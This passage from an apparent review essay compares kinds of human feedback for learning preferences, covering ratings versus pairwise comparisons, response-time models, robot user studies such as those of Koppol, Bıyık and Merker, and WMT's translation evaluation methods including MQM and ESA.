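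The revised figures support a weaker version of this conclusion. Comparisons still have fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but most of the gaps are only two to four percentage points, and comparisons have more errors for taglines. Only the gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce, according to a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, reanalysed six of the tasks, leaving out the circles. They tested whether direct comparisons and converted ratings could have come from the same pattern of choices. They found a clear difference with all six tasks combined (p = 0.003). When they tested each task separately, only ages showed a clear difference (p = 0.001), and distances showed no sign of one (p = 0.75).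 The distance result fits the revised 20% error for rated distances better than the original 46%.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the difference is greater for more subjective judgements, since ages, taglines and search results had the lowest p-values. The result for ages may have another explanation, because workers in that task compared only some of the possible pairs. Each pair therefore probably received more answers, which makes a difference easier to detect. The test also shows only that the answers differ, not which kind is more accurate.

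### Seconds per answer

Workers finished the comparison version of every task faster, which Shah and colleagues take as evidence that comparisons are typically quicker to collect. But these times are for whole tasks, and the workers who compared seem to have given half as many answers, since ten photos make ten ratings but only five pairs.

The response counts in the reanalysis confirm this. For the ten photos, Rastogi and colleagues list 225 comparisons and 275 comparisons converted from ratings. Together that makes 500, or exactly five for each of the 100 workers. The other tasks fit the same pattern, with one comparison per two items. (The spelling task falls 12 short, perhaps because some workers counted the same number of mistakes in two paragraphs and the researchers dropped the ties.)

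Dividing the revised times by the number of answers gives a different picture:

| Task | Comparisons per worker | Ratings per worker | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Piano notes | 5 | 10 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Distances | 8 | 16 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Search results | 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Misspelled words | 4 | 8 | 79 | 66 |
| Taglines | 5 | 10 | 50 | 34 |

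Comparisons took slightly less time than ratings in the age task, about the same time in the piano note task, and more time in the other four. In the 2014 figures, comparisons were also faster for distances and misspelled words, so the result for those two tasks depends on which figures are right. The times for taglines are the same in both sets of figures, with a comparison taking nearly 50% longer than a rating.

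This calculation is slightly biased against comparisons, because the times may include reading the instructions, and workers who made comparisons spread that reading over fewer answers. If the instructions took 25 seconds to read, the two methods would be about equal for distances and search results. For taglines, the instructions would have to take 160 seconds, which seems too long even though workers also had to read a product description.

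Workers earned 20 cents for either version, so a comparison of two ages cost the researchers four cents and a rating two. At the median times, workers made about $23 an hour comparing ages and $1.37 an hour counting misspelled words.

If a researcher only needs to know which photo in each of five particular pairs shows the older person, comparisons are the better choice, even though they give half as many answers. People make fewer errors and take less than half the time. But the ten ratings also give an order for the other 40 possible pairs and an estimate of how many years apart the people are.

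### When lower noise is enough

A comparison gives at most one bit of information and a rating can give several, so comparisons aren't necessarily better just because they have a lower error rate. Shah and colleagues therefore tested which method gives better final estimates from the same number of answers.

The analysis assumes that every item has a true value. A rating is that value plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two values plus a random error with standard deviation σ_o, and picks the item whose value seems higher. This is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to the noisy-rationality model, with a small σ_o corresponding to a large β.

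For ratings the calculation is short. If people give n ratings spread evenly over d items, each item receives n/d of them. Averaging reduces the squared error in proportion, so the expected squared error per item is

dσ_c² / n

For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible method has a worst-case squared error per item between

0.0008κ · dσ_o² / n  and  (5/κ²) · dσ_o² / n

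Here κ depends on how far apart the items can be. It is the chance of a right answer times the chance of a wrong one when someone compares the two most different items allowed, so it can't exceed 0.25.

The errors for ratings and comparisons are both proportional to d/n, where d is the number of items and n is the number of answers. Once there are enough answers for the theorem to apply, collecting more can't change which method is better. That depends only on how noisy each method is and how widely the items are spread.

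The theorem doesn't establish how low the noise in comparisons has to be, because its two limits are too far apart. Even at κ = 0.25, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. Comparisons are certain to do better only if σ_c is at least nine times σ_o, and ratings only if σ_c is less than about a seventieth of σ_o. Almost any real task would fall in between. Shah et al. don't close the gap in their 2015 paper or its 2016 journal version. In both, they replace the numbers with unspecified constants and leave the exact threshold to future work.

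A standard large-sample approximation gives a squared error per item of about (π/4) · dσ_o² / n for comparisons when the items are close together relative to the noise. In that case, comparisons are more accurate than the same number of ratings if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. The threshold is lower when the items are further apart, because people almost always pick the same item and their answers reveal little about the size of the gap.

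The experiments don't show that comparisons meet this threshold. Subtracting one rating from another combines the errors of both, so a converted comparison has noise of √2 σ_c, or about 1.41σ_c. If direct comparisons have fewer errors than converted ones, σ_o must be below 1.41σ_c, but it could still be above 1.13σ_c. In 2015 Shah and colleagues inferred that σ_o was smaller than σ_c, but in the journal version they claim only that it is smaller than √2 σ_c, which is as much as the error rates support. Comparisons can therefore be more accurate than converted ratings and still be less useful than an equal number of unconverted ratings.

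The threshold also depends on how long each answer takes. Comparing the two methods for equal working time means multiplying each squared error by the seconds one answer takes. At the measured speeds, comparisons would be the better use of time if σ_o is below 1.20σ_c for ages, or below 0.93σ_c for taglines. If reading takes up nearly all the time, as it might with two long chatbot replies, a comparison could take twice as long as a rating, and the threshold would be about 0.80σ_c.

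All these thresholds assume that rating errors are independent, which favors ratings. Some people give high scores to everything, and people's standards can drift during a session. Averaging more answers from the same person doesn't remove such a bias, but a comparison largely avoids it because the person judges both items by the same standard.

### Estimates from five workers

Shah and colleagues also compared the final estimates directly for the three tasks that had known answers and suitable data. They picked five workers at random from each version, combined each group's answers into one set of estimates, and repeated this 100 times. They measured the squared error of the estimates and scored the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one.

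| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Ranking, comparing | Ranking, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Five workers gave half as many comparisons as ratings, which put comparisons at a disadvantage. Comparisons still produced better rankings in all three tasks. Their squared error was lower in two tasks and almost the same for misspelled words, where the two methods had the most similar error rates. For piano notes, the five workers who compared would have needed about five and a half minutes in total, against 11 for the five who rated. An organiser who pays per task or per minute would choose comparisons here, even though a single comparison takes as long as a single rating.

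The result for distances is doubtful, however. When the researchers revised the error of the rated distances from 46% to 20%, they left the ranking score at 0.085. A single worker who puts 80% of pairs in the right order should score about 0.6, and five workers together would normally do better. A score of 0.085 is roughly what a 46% error rate would produce. A few wild guesses may have spoiled the averages, or the score may come from the same faulty data as the original error rate. The piano notes are therefore better evidence for comparisons than the more dramatic result for distances.

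### Testing both methods first

Shah and colleagues advise anyone choosing between the two methods to try both on a few items with known answers, measure the noise in each, and then consult the theorem. The trial is a good idea, but the theorem's bounds are too wide to determine which method to use. A more direct test would be to give each method the same amount of paid time, turn the answers into estimates, and see which estimates are closer to the truth.

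"A few" items may also be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for circles, a trial would need about 130 answers from each method. For the gap in ages, 13% against 17%, it would need about 1,250 from each. A small trial will therefore detect only large differences, which is acceptable if the organiser just wants to avoid a bad mistake.

For matters of taste, such as taglines, an organiser would have to measure agreement instead. In the revised figures, workers who compared taglines disagreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% that coin flips would produce. An organiser couldn't tell from that number alone whether the workers were careless or had different tastes.

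### Choosing which items to compare

The same number of comparisons can reveal more or less depending on how the organiser pairs the items. Suppose people compare the first item with the second, the second with the third, and so on in a chain. To estimate the gap between the ends, the learner has to add up the estimates of all the gaps in between, and the errors in those estimates accumulate.

Shah and colleagues calculate that when comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of items. In a chain, the worst-case error grows at least with the cube. Going from 10 items to 20 with the same number of comparisons multiplies the error by four when they are spread evenly and by at least eight in a chain. Comparing every item with a single reference item also limits the growth to the square, which is convenient if people can get to know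 the reference well.

They tested five such arrangements on Mechanical Turk with circles, ages and distances, using 140 workers for each task. Comparing all possible pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest, as the theory predicts. The theory also covers questions in which people pick the best of several items. For a small fixed number of items per question, this changes the size of the error but not how fast it falls as answers come in. (Best-worst scaling, in which people pick both the best and the worst item, is a related design for scoring text.)

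### Asking how much better

An ordinary comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) instead had people compare two robot trajectories with a slider, moving it further towards one the more they preferred it. In simulations, the robot learned more from the slider than from plain choices, and the results of two user studies were consistent with this.

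A slider is most useful when the learner can already predict the choice. Suppose it can predict that the mug's owner will prefer the route around the laptop, but four strengths of preference are equally likely. If she never errs, asking which route she prefers provides no information, while a slider with four positions, one for each strength, provides two bits.

That advantage is easily lost, though. If she picks the right position only half the time, and otherwise one of the other three at random, the slider yields 0.21 bits. People also differ in what they mean by "much better", so a slider brings back some of the calibration problems of ratings. The learner can guard against this by fitting a separate scale for each person, or by using only the direction of the answer if the strength seems unreliable. Setting a slider may also take longer than pressing a button.

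### Time as part of the answer

People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is without asking the person. The software records the time anyway, so the person does no extra work.

Their method builds on a psychological model of choice called *drift diffusion*. The person accumulates noisy evidence about the two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. If v is the strength of the preference and a is the amount of evidence she needs before answering, the model predicts (with the noise scaled to one):

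Chance of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

Average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

Suppose a = 1. When v rises from 2 to 3, her chance of choosing the preferred option goes from 98.2% to 99.8%. A learner given only her choices would need hundreds of them to detect the change. But her average decision time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33, which a learner could detect much sooner.

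Researchers can also combine choices with response times. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the average choice divided by the average time equals v/a, the strength of the preference (v) relative to the person's caution (a). Li and colleagues found that response times help most with strong preferences, where the choices alone are too predictable to reveal much. In simulations based on three existing human datasets, adding response times made learning considerably faster.

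The model describes only the time spent deciding, but the recorded time also includes reading, replaying a video, moving the mouse and looking away from the screen. For a quick choice between two pictures, this extra time may be small enough to ignore or steady enough to subtract. The 50 seconds that workers took to compare two taglines must have included much more than deciding, and with longer texts a slow answer may mean only that the text was long. To use response time for longer texts, the software would have to record when the person finished reading, or the learner would have to estimate reading time from the text's length and the person's usual speed.

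## User studies that put several feedback types side by side

In the timed experiments on ages, piano notes and taglines, each worker gave only ratings or only comparisons. When the same people give several kinds of feedback, researchers can also ask them which kind was hardest and which they would use again. Most studies of this sort use a robot or a game, so they can include demonstrations too.

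### A lunar lander and twenty photos

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, studied 144 online workers, half on each of two tasks. One task involved a simulated spacecraft that had to land upright between two flags, and the other involved one-word captions for photos. Everyone gave feedback in four ways and answered five questions for each.

| Feedback | Lander task | Caption task |
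|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Land the spacecraft with the keyboard | Type a caption |
| Rating | Give a video of a landing a thumbs up or down | Give a proposed caption a thumbs up or down |
| Comparison | Pick the better of two videos | Pick the better of two captions |
| Selection | Mark the best part of a video with a slider | Mark the parts of the photo that best justify a caption |

Three people in each task followed each of the 24 possible orders of the four kinds of feedback, so practice and tiredness should have affected all four kinds about equally.

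The software timed every answer. It also measured how much attention participants had to spare by recording how quickly they pressed a key when a circle on the screen turned pink. Participants rated their confidence after each answer, and their mental effort, frustration and ease of use after each set of five. At the end they ranked the four kinds of feedback. The table lists the statistically significant differences and the rankings.

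| Measure | Lander task | Caption task |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | Selection slowest, then comparison | Selection slowest |
| Mental effort, as rated | Selection highest; comparison higher than rating | Selection highest |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower during demonstration than during rating | Fastest during selection |
| Confidence in each answer | Higher for demonstration and rating than for the other two | Highest for demonstration, then rating |
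| Frustration | Selection highest | Selection highest |
| Order of preference | Demonstration, comparison, rating, selection | Rating, comparison, demonstration, selection |

In the lander task, comparisons took longer than demonstrations, even though comparisons have a reputation for being easy. This was probably because people had to watch two videos to make a comparison but only had to fly once to give a demonstration.

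Demonstrations were among the easiest types of feedback to give, even though they have by far the most possible answers and Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to rise with that number. The researchers suggest that people flying the lander don't consider every trajectory they could fly. The large choice set can make a demonstration very informative, and it doesn't seem to add to the person's effort. But the noisy-rationality model treats people as if they had weighed all those options, which they probably haven't.

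In the moon-landing simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one error-free demonstration was worth about 25 comparisons. If a demonstration also takes less time than a single comparison, it is clearly the better one to request first. But Koppol and colleagues didn't train a learner on their participants' answers, so they measured what giving feedback demanded of participants but not how much information the feedback contained. A participant could quickly and confidently give several demonstrations that all crash the lander, which would show a learner the wrong behavior.

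Reaction times didn't match people's ratings of effort. People in the caption task reacted fastest to the pink circle while marking parts of a photo, which they rated as the hardest work. The researchers suggest that slower answers gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. It may also be that people can pause to press a key while marking a still photo but not while landing a spacecraft. That would also explain why people in the lander task reacted more slowly during demonstrations than during ratings, even though they didn't rate demonstrations as clearly harder. If so, reaction times measure how easily people can interrupt a task as well as how hard they are thinking.

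People's preferences weren't a reliable guide to effort either. In the lander task they preferred comparisons to ratings, even though comparisons took longer, felt harder and left them less confident.

The poor result for selection is weak evidence about corrections, because nobody in the study corrected anything. Koppol and colleagues put the two in one category, "evaluating", because in both the person decides which part of a run to respond to. But marking the part of a photo that justifies a caption is closer to an explanation, and pushing a robot arm away from a laptop could be much easier or much harder than either version of the task. Five answers of each kind are also too few to show which kind becomes tiring.

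### When fatigue sets the limit

Shankar and colleagues were mainly concerned about fatigue. Their ten participants with paralysis took about four minutes to complete the questionnaire and six to give free comments. In 30 minutes, they completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons, or one every 44 seconds.

Those 153 comparisons covered every possible pair. Shankar and colleagues argue that even a smaller, well-chosen set would be too demanding for these participants, but they didn't test this. A rough calculation suggests that it depends on how much a person's preferences vary between situations. The questionnaire covered seven situations, and the study dealt with three settings: the robot's speed, its distance and how often it notifies the user. If each setting had three levels, there would be 27 combinations. For someone who wants the same combination throughout, five ideal comparisons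 could identify it in under four minutes. For someone who might want a different combination in each situation, there would be just over 33 bits to learn, which would take at least 34 comparisons, or about 25 minutes.

A questionnaire is faster in the second case because she can name the setting she wants. This works as long as the settings have names and she and the robot agree on what "slow" means.

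The researchers used every pair to allow for circular preferences. They give the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle her. These preferences aren't circular, because she could still rank the four combinations from best to worst. A learner that compared whole combinations could use her ranking to skip some pairs.

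The comments ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73, which takes about half a minute to say at an ordinary pace. Participants could also type, which is slower, but they probably spent much of the six minutes watching the robot. If so, a few more sentences would add little time.

A language model turned each person's comments into rules for the robot, such as keeping further away when it approaches from the side. Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. The researchers didn't run the same checks for the questionnaire or the comparisons, so the study can't show which method teaches the robot best.

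### Four more demonstrations or fifteen comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues did test what the robot learned. Fifteen people trained a Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers because the two methods taught the robot about equally well in simulation. The 15 comparisons therefore stood in for four demonstrations, or nearly four comparisons each. (That is fewer than the 10 to 25 comparisons that a first demonstration was worth in their other simulations, as one would expect if later demonstrations add less.)

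With real people, the two methods were no longer equal. Participants watched both robots in a new layout, judged that the one trained partly on comparisons did the task better, and preferred that method for future training. Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal, because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the robot in one of the test layouts.

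Human error probably contributed, since many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. Bıyık and colleagues also blame the lack of variety in the training layouts, which would affect even a perfect teacher's demonstrations. Whatever the cause, the estimate from simulated people of how many comparisons a demonstration is worth was wrong for real people.

Participants didn't rate the method with comparisons as clearly easier (p = 0.297). The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting, and several participants complained. In a later experiment, the researchers avoided most of the wait by having the program choose from 500,000 questions prepared in advance, so comparisons don't have to involve long waits. One participant also found it hard to tell what the comparisons were asking, perhaps because the program chose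 them by volume removal, which can favour questions that people can't answer.

### Mixing demonstrations, corrections and rankings

None of these three studies included corrections. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* included them in an experiment with 15 people and a Franka arm. Five people taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, five taught it to keep its distance from them, and five taught it to scoop and pour. Each person taught the same task to four learning programs, giving each program six answers.

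| Learning program | The six answers | Total time | Tasks in which it did clearly worse than the mixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, by Mehta and Losey | Two demonstrations, two corrections, two rankings | About 10 minutes | |
| Behavioural cloning | Six demonstrations | About 10 minutes | Keeping its distance |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Six demonstrations | Over 15 minutes | All three |
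| A method designed for Atari games | Two demonstrations, four comparisons | Over 15 minutes | All three |

The researchers measured success by regret, here the gap in reward between the robot's motion and the ideal one. The mixed program had the lowest average regret in every task. But the researchers changed the learning program along with the feedback, so this doesn't show that mixing feedback is better. Two of the programs received six demonstrations each and still produced different results. To isolate the effect of the feedback, the researchers would have to give the same program different kinds of feedback.

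The two slower programs took an extra five minutes to compute the robot's behaviour, and participants may have rated them lower because of the delay. Participants found all four programs about equally easy to give feedback to, and showed no clear preference between the mixed program and behavioural cloning, which took about the same time as each other. Two corrections and two rankings presumably require less pushing than four more demonstrations, but with only six answers per program, the difference may have been too small to notice.

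Mehta and Losey let participants give two of the other programs corrections instead of full demonstrations. But after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from what participants wanted that they kept demonstrating the whole motion. A correction saves work only when most of the motion is already right, which is a practical reason to start with demonstrations, separate from the argument about information gain.

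### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

The value of a demonstration also depends on what the person is paying attention to. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a task much like the mug example, in which people guide a robot arm to keep a mug upright, close to the table and away from both a laptop and people. Few demonstrators can keep all four aims in mind at once. If the distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the learner can't infer whether the person doesn't care about it or was concentrating on something else.

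The program looks for features that vary more than they would if someone were controlling them. The robot then names one in a sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people tried three versions of a robot's request for more demonstrations. In one, the robot only made the request. In another, it first showed them its current behaviour. In the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. For each version, people gave three demonstrations on each of two problems, and the learner combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations.

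| Request | Change in reward | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Seconds per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| Robot shows its behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 |

The reward scale runs from 0 for the worst available trajectory to 1 for the best, so these changes are only about 2% of the range. Still, demonstrations improved the result only when the robot named the feature, and otherwise made it slightly worse. The differences in workload and time could easily be due to chance, so people seem to have provided more useful information for about the same effort.

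Most of the gain depended on how the learner interpreted the new demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the learner used a high β for that feature and a low one for everything else. The change fell from +0.021 to −0.017 when the learner treated all demonstrations alike. The differences between the three versions were no longer clear when the researchers applied the high-and-low weighting to all of them. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by giving the learner good reason to assume people paid attention to it.

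Participants' own accounts partly support that assumption. When the robot named the feature, they said they had emphasised it in 23 of 24 cases, though in 11 of those they also emphasised other features. But watching a robot make a mistake can evidently mislead people about its cause. Participants missed the relevant feature in 9 of 24 cases after watching the robot's behaviour, compared with 4 of 24 without guidance.

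Five people preferred the version that named the feature, five the one that showed the robot's behaviour, and two the one without guidance. Some found it easier to repair a motion they had seen than to work from a description. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, but a robot that relied on its own diagnosis would sometimes direct people's attention to the wrong one.

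The same team later applied this idea to comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations, keep what they reveal about the features that people handled carefully, and discard what they seem to imply about the rest. The program then picks comparisons in which the two trajectories differ on the neglected features, and tells the person which features to look at. In simulation, starting this way improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when there were few questions. With real people, both changes improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further.

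The method is risky because the learner assumes people ignore every feature the robot doesn't name. Suppose the robot asks the mug's owner to think about its distance from her, but she picks a trajectory because it stays further from her laptop. The learner will then misjudge how close it may come to her. This could happen fairly often, since people in the earlier study often emphasised other features despite the robot's request.

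### Measuring effort and learning in the same people

Researchers rarely measure people's effort and the robot's learning together. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to robots. It lists five that measured mental workload and seven that measured how efficiently the robot learned. No study is on both lists, even though the review included only studies that measured effects on both the person and the robot. Three of the five workload studies did measure how well the robot performed its task. Eight of the 20 studies counted the answers people gave, and at least ten had fewer than 25 participants.

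The experiments in this section and two related ones show a similar gap:

| Study | Kinds of feedback | Measure of effort | Measure of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koppol and colleagues | Demonstration, rating, comparison, selection | Time, reactions, ratings of effort | None |
| Shankar and colleagues | Questionnaire, comparisons, comments | Time, NASA-TLX | Judgements of the rules from comments only |
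| Bıyık and colleagues | Demonstrations, with or without comparisons | Rated ease | Participants' judgement of the robot |
| Mehta and Losey | Demonstrations, corrections and rankings in different mixtures | Rated ease, total time | Regret |
| Merker and colleagues, first study | Demonstrations only | Time, NASA-TLX | True reward of the learned behaviour |
| *CRED* | Comparisons only | NASA-TLX | Correlation with the true reward |
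| Ghosal and colleagues | Demonstrations and comparisons | Planned length of the session | Accuracy of the learned reward |

The clearest measurements of how much feedback reveals and how much effort it takes come from studies of a single kind of feedback. *CRED*, for example, tested three ways of choosing which comparisons to ask people to make. In one task, the method people found least demanding also learned best, with a median correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, against 0.75 and 0.51 for the other two. Better questions can therefore improve learning without adding to people's workload, but the study doesn't show whether another kind of feedback would have worked better than comparisons.

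Ghosal and colleagues come close to a full test, since each participant gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons. But they planned about 45 minutes for the whole session, and that figure doesn't show how long each kind of feedback took. Everyone also gave demonstrations first and under time pressure, so practice, fatigue and the controls could all have affected the result.

Most of these studies also tell participants what the robot should do. Shankar and colleagues instead asked people what they wanted for themselves. This is closer to how someone would use a household robot, but it leaves no known reward to check the results against.

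In most studies, researchers also decide when participants give feedback. Coroiu and colleagues ran a virtual-reality experiment with a robot in which some people gave feedback when prompted and others gave it whenever they wanted. The volunteered feedback better reflected how safe people felt near the robot. Studies that prompt for every answer may therefore underestimate kinds of feedback that people would normally volunteer, such as corrections and comments.

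A more direct test would give each participant the same amount of time, perhaps ten minutes, with each kind of feedback, in random order. Participants could rate their workload after each session, and the same learning program could produce one behaviour from each set of answers. If the goal was assigned, the researchers could calculate each behaviour's regret. If the program was learning what the participant herself wanted, they could show her the behaviours without saying which feedback produced them and ask which she prefers. Bıyık and colleagues used a similar test to compare two ways of choosing questions.

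## Annotation campaigns that score machine-written text

Machine translation researchers have judged the same kind of material for decades, whereas user studies with robots are usually one-off experiments. They have also changed their method several times, so they probably have the longest record of how different kinds of feedback on text compare. People were scoring machine translations as early as 1966. Since 2006, teams have entered their systems in an annual evaluation at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation. All the systems translate the same texts, and people judge the results.

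The field relies on people because a text can have many good translations, so a program can't check each one against an answer key. A text can also have many good summaries, and researchers have tried several of the same methods on them. In both cases, judges can at least check the output against the original text.

Five methods matter most:

| Method | What the annotator sees | What the annotator does |
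|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Two or more versions | Puts them in order |
| Direct assessment (DA) | One version | Gives it a score from 0 to 100 |
| Best-worst scaling | Usually four items | Picks the best and the worst |
| Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) | One version | Marks each error and gives it a severity and a category, such as terminology or style |
| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | One version | Marks each error as minor or major, then gives the passage a score from 0 to 100 |

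Ranking two versions is a comparison, and direct assessment is a rating. MQM and ESA add a simple kind of explanation, because annotators mark what was wrong with the translation.

MQM calculates a score from the marks, usually by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major one. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and the same passage printed twice scores −20, though the translation is no worse. ESA avoids this by letting the annotator decide how much the errors matter overall.

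### Picking the best and worst of four

If an annotator reads four summaries and picks A as the best and D as the worst, that one answer gives the order of five of the six pairs. A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. Only the order of B and C is unknown.

She could have picked any of the four as best and any of the remaining three as worst. That makes 12 possible answers, which can carry at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A full ranking has 24 possible orders and can carry at most about 4.6 bits. The extra bit is the order of B and C. The five pairs her answer settles carry less than five bits because the order of some pairs follows from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats D, then A beats D.

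Errors remove much of this information. In the example with four routes past the laptop, picking the best and worst routes yields 0.76 bits at β = 2, assuming the owner picks the worst by the same formula with the signs reversed. That is more than a demonstration yields (0.68) and less than a full ranking (0.88).

She also has to read all four texts. At 240 words a minute, four 20-word posts take 20 seconds to read, but four 300-word chatbot replies take five minutes, and by the end she may need to reread the first. When reading takes most of the time, it makes sense to divide the ceiling by the number of texts:

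| Question | Texts to read | Ceiling in bits | Ceiling per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best and worst of four | 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Best-worst scaling has a clear advantage over comparisons here. The figure for scores is much less meaningful, because nobody can reliably tell a translation that deserves a 71 from one that deserves a 72.

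Researchers score each item by subtracting the share of times it was chosen as worst from the share of times it was chosen as best, as *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) explains. An item that appears in eight sets, and is chosen as best in four and worst in one, scores 0.375. These scores are only relative, so if all four summaries in a set misstate the article, one of them still counts as the best.

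According to *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), twice as many sets as items is enough for best-worst scaling to produce reliable scores. For 1,000 replies of 300 words, that means 2,000 sets and about 167 hours of reading. In that time, annotators could rate every reply eight times, so a fair test would compare best-worst scaling with eight ratings per reply.

The best-known test, Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), used much shorter items. People judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, and best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results than a rating scale with the same total number of annotations. But a best-worst annotation covers four terms and a rating covers one, so best-worst scaling requires more reading for the same number of annotations. The extra reading hardly matters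 for single words but could matter a great deal for paragraphs.

For summaries, the evidence also favours best-worst scaling. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked crowd workers whether summaries of news articles were faithful to the originals. Best-worst scaling was more reliable across two collections of summaries, while the reliability of the rating scale depended heavily on the collection and the design of the evaluation. A rating scale may therefore work well for some summaries, but an organiser would have to test it on similar material first.

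### Why WMT kept changing its method

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, trace most of WMT's changes:

| Campaigns | Main method | Reason for adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Separate scores for meaning and fluency | Scoring was already the established method |
| 2008–2016 | Ranking | It took less effort than scoring, and annotators agreed more |
| 2017–2021 | Direct assessment | It gives each translation a score of its own |
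| 2022–2023 | Direct assessment with descriptions of points on the scale | The descriptions increased agreement |
| 2024–2025 | ESA | It is cheaper than MQM and ranks systems better than direct assessment |
| 2026 | ESA with several translations on screen | It takes less time per translation, and annotators agree more |

The first change is consistent with the timed experiments on Mechanical Turk, where comparisons usually had fewer errors than converted ratings. But ranking becomes harder when there are too many systems to show at once. A system that annotators happen to compare only with the strongest ones will look worse than it is, and researchers need a statistical model to correct for this. With direct assessment, they can just average the scores.

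Direct assessment had its own problems, which became more serious as translations improved. In 2018, one team used scores from bilingual crowd workers and found no significant difference between its system and a professional translator. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives two reasons for caution. The studies that supported using crowd workers had tested older, weaker systems, and annotators who judge sentences in isolation can't spot errors that show up only in context, such as a term that changes from one sentence to the next.

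For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues then had professional translators use MQM to judge the top systems from WMT's 2020 campaign in two language pairs, with access to the whole document. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics also outperformed the crowd workers. The professionals used a different method and saw more context, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from their skill. It still gave WMT good reason to doubt that more crowd scores would fix the ranking, since averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the crowd shares.

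From 2021, WMT used MQM for its tests of automatic metrics but kept direct assessment for the main evaluation, largely because of the price. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that judging a passage with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as direct assessment, because trained annotators can charge twice as much and marking errors takes longer. For some languages, organisers can't find trained annotators. But direct assessment gave doubtful results in the 2023 campaign, where it put the human translation first in only two of eight language pairs.

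### Time, cost and agreement with ESA

Kocmi and colleagues designed ESA as a compromise between the two. They tested it on English-to-German translations from the 2023 campaign, with 207 passages from each of 12 systems and a human translator. Ten annotators experienced with MQM used that method, and eight bilingual annotators used ESA. Ten translators later did a second ESA run. The researchers also compared both methods with MQM labels that WMT had already collected from another group.

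| Measure | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per passage, all annotators together | 29 | 38 |
| Median seconds per passage, averaged over annotators | 34 | 49 |
| Hourly pay, relative to ESA | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM labels | 74 of 78 | 74 of 78 |
| Agreement between two groups on single passages (Kendall's tau) | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The researchers calculated that ESA was 23% to 32% faster than MQM. With the difference in pay included, an ESA passage cost a little over a third as much as an MQM passage. The researchers had no times for direct assessment, so the study doesn't show how much more ESA costs than a plain score, or test the estimate that MQM costs ten times as much as a plain score.

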